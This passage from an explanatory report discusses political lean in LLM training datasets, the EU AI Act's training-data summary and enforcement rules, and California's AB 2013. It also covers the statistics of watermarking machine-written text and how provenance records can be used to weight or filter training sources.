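| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The posttraining data in the last two rows contains less political text than the pretraining data, but a larger share of that text leans left.

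The exact ratios depend on the classifiers. On news articles that people had labelled, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. The instructions also defined left and right by American party politics, which fits some documents poorly.

Ceron and colleagues also matched page addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. Political documents from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of the Olmo 3 pretraining sample, compared with 0.20% from right-leaning outlets. The researchers could not do this for the Pile or Olmo 3's posttraining data, which have no source addresses.

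They call this check "classifier-free", but they counted only documents their classifier had already labelled left or right. Their list also had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. The check supports the direction of the imbalance but is not fully independent evidence.

The study then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the training data, the researchers calculated

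stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the data's stance is 0.5. The study measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each with varied wording. The data's stances and the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

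A high correlation is not strong evidence that the models' views came from this data. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results do not establish a cause. They argue for documenting what the data contains, not for including equal amounts of left and right text.

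### What developers must disclose

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this audit on most commercial models. The European Union's AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is far less detailed than an open dataset. The rules appear in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025):

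| Provenance field | What the EU summary must include |
|---|---|
| Page | Nothing about individual pages |
| Publisher | Domain names for the top 10% of scraped domains, by amount of content |
| Controller | Nothing |
| Date | The period when the developer collected the data |
| Licence | Limited information about licensed data |
| Machine rewrites | Names of models on the market that generated training data, and a description of any others |

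Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains, or 1,000 domains. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the 10% rule applied to each type of content, such as text or images, or to all content combined.

The summary also does not have to include the mixture, meaning how much text came from each source and how many epochs it got. Developers report the total size of their text data in one of three very broad ranges. Two models could have identical summaries even if one trained on Wikipedia six times and the other used only part of it. The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used a domain that is not on the list.

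The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a summary must be public by the time the model reaches the EU market. A developer that continues training on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a significant change.

Compliance started slowly. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five on 242 criteria. The Swiss model family Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft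 answered a question about public datasets by saying that it follows the law on personal information.

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Around that time, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries, though on pages that were hard to find. OpenAI has also published one, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is dated 2 September and covers later releases of the model as well.

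The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When enforcing the rules, the Office does not check whether a developer used a particular work.

California's AB 2013 also requires summaries of training datasets. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In November 2026, xAI, which is challenging the law, asked a federal appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to block it temporarily. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

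### Marking machine-written text

Records of machine rewriting are most likely to be incomplete for text that was rewritten before a crawler collected it. A page may contain unlabelled chatbot text. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in text, images and other content that their systems generate. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on marking.

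One signatory, OpenAI, uses C2PA, which attaches a signed record of origin to a file, and SynthID, which hides a watermark in the content. As of August, OpenAI had extended these methods to audio but said text would come later, as standards matured.

Text is difficult to mark because people copy words without copying the file. A C2PA record attached to a document does not follow a paragraph that someone pastes into a blog. A watermark can follow it, because the mark lies in the choice of words. In one simple design, a secret key puts half of the vocabulary on a list, and the model chooses listed tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts the listed tokens, m, in a text of n tokens and calculates

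z = (m − n/2) / √(n/4)

Unmarked text has an average z of about 0. Suppose the model picks listed tokens 70% of the time:

| Text | Tokens | Listed tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| One copied sentence | 25 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Passage after a paraphrase replaces 60% of its tokens | 200 | 116 | 2.3 |

A score of 5.7 would almost never occur by chance. Scores of 2.0 or 2.3 would occur in about 1% to 2% of unmarked texts, causing millions of false alarms in a crawl of billions of pages. A developer who paraphrases web pages for training would also weaken the marks in them, even without trying to hide anything.

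### Acting on a provenance record

A complete record would show who published a claim and when, but not whether the claim is true. For example, a statistics office can publish a wrong figure that an anonymous blogger later corrects.

Provenance could still help a developer judge how much evidence supports a claim, because it can show which pages depend on the same source. In the earlier bridge example, five web pages contradicted an encyclopedia about the opening year. If a record showed that all five had taken the date from one tourist leaflet, a developer could give each page a fifth of its usual weight so that together they counted as one, though the leaflet might still be right.

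Developers can also use a record of sources to filter training text. When researchers removed the *New York Times*' own site from a training set, passages from its articles remained in text from other sites. A record of copies would let a developer remove those too. Developers can instead keep the text and label its source, so that the model can learn how sources differ.

FineWeb keeps the addresses of pages from government-controlled outlets, but a developer has to use those addresses to reduce the pages' weight in training. Blocking every such outlet would remove propaganda, but it would also remove flood warnings and election timetables.
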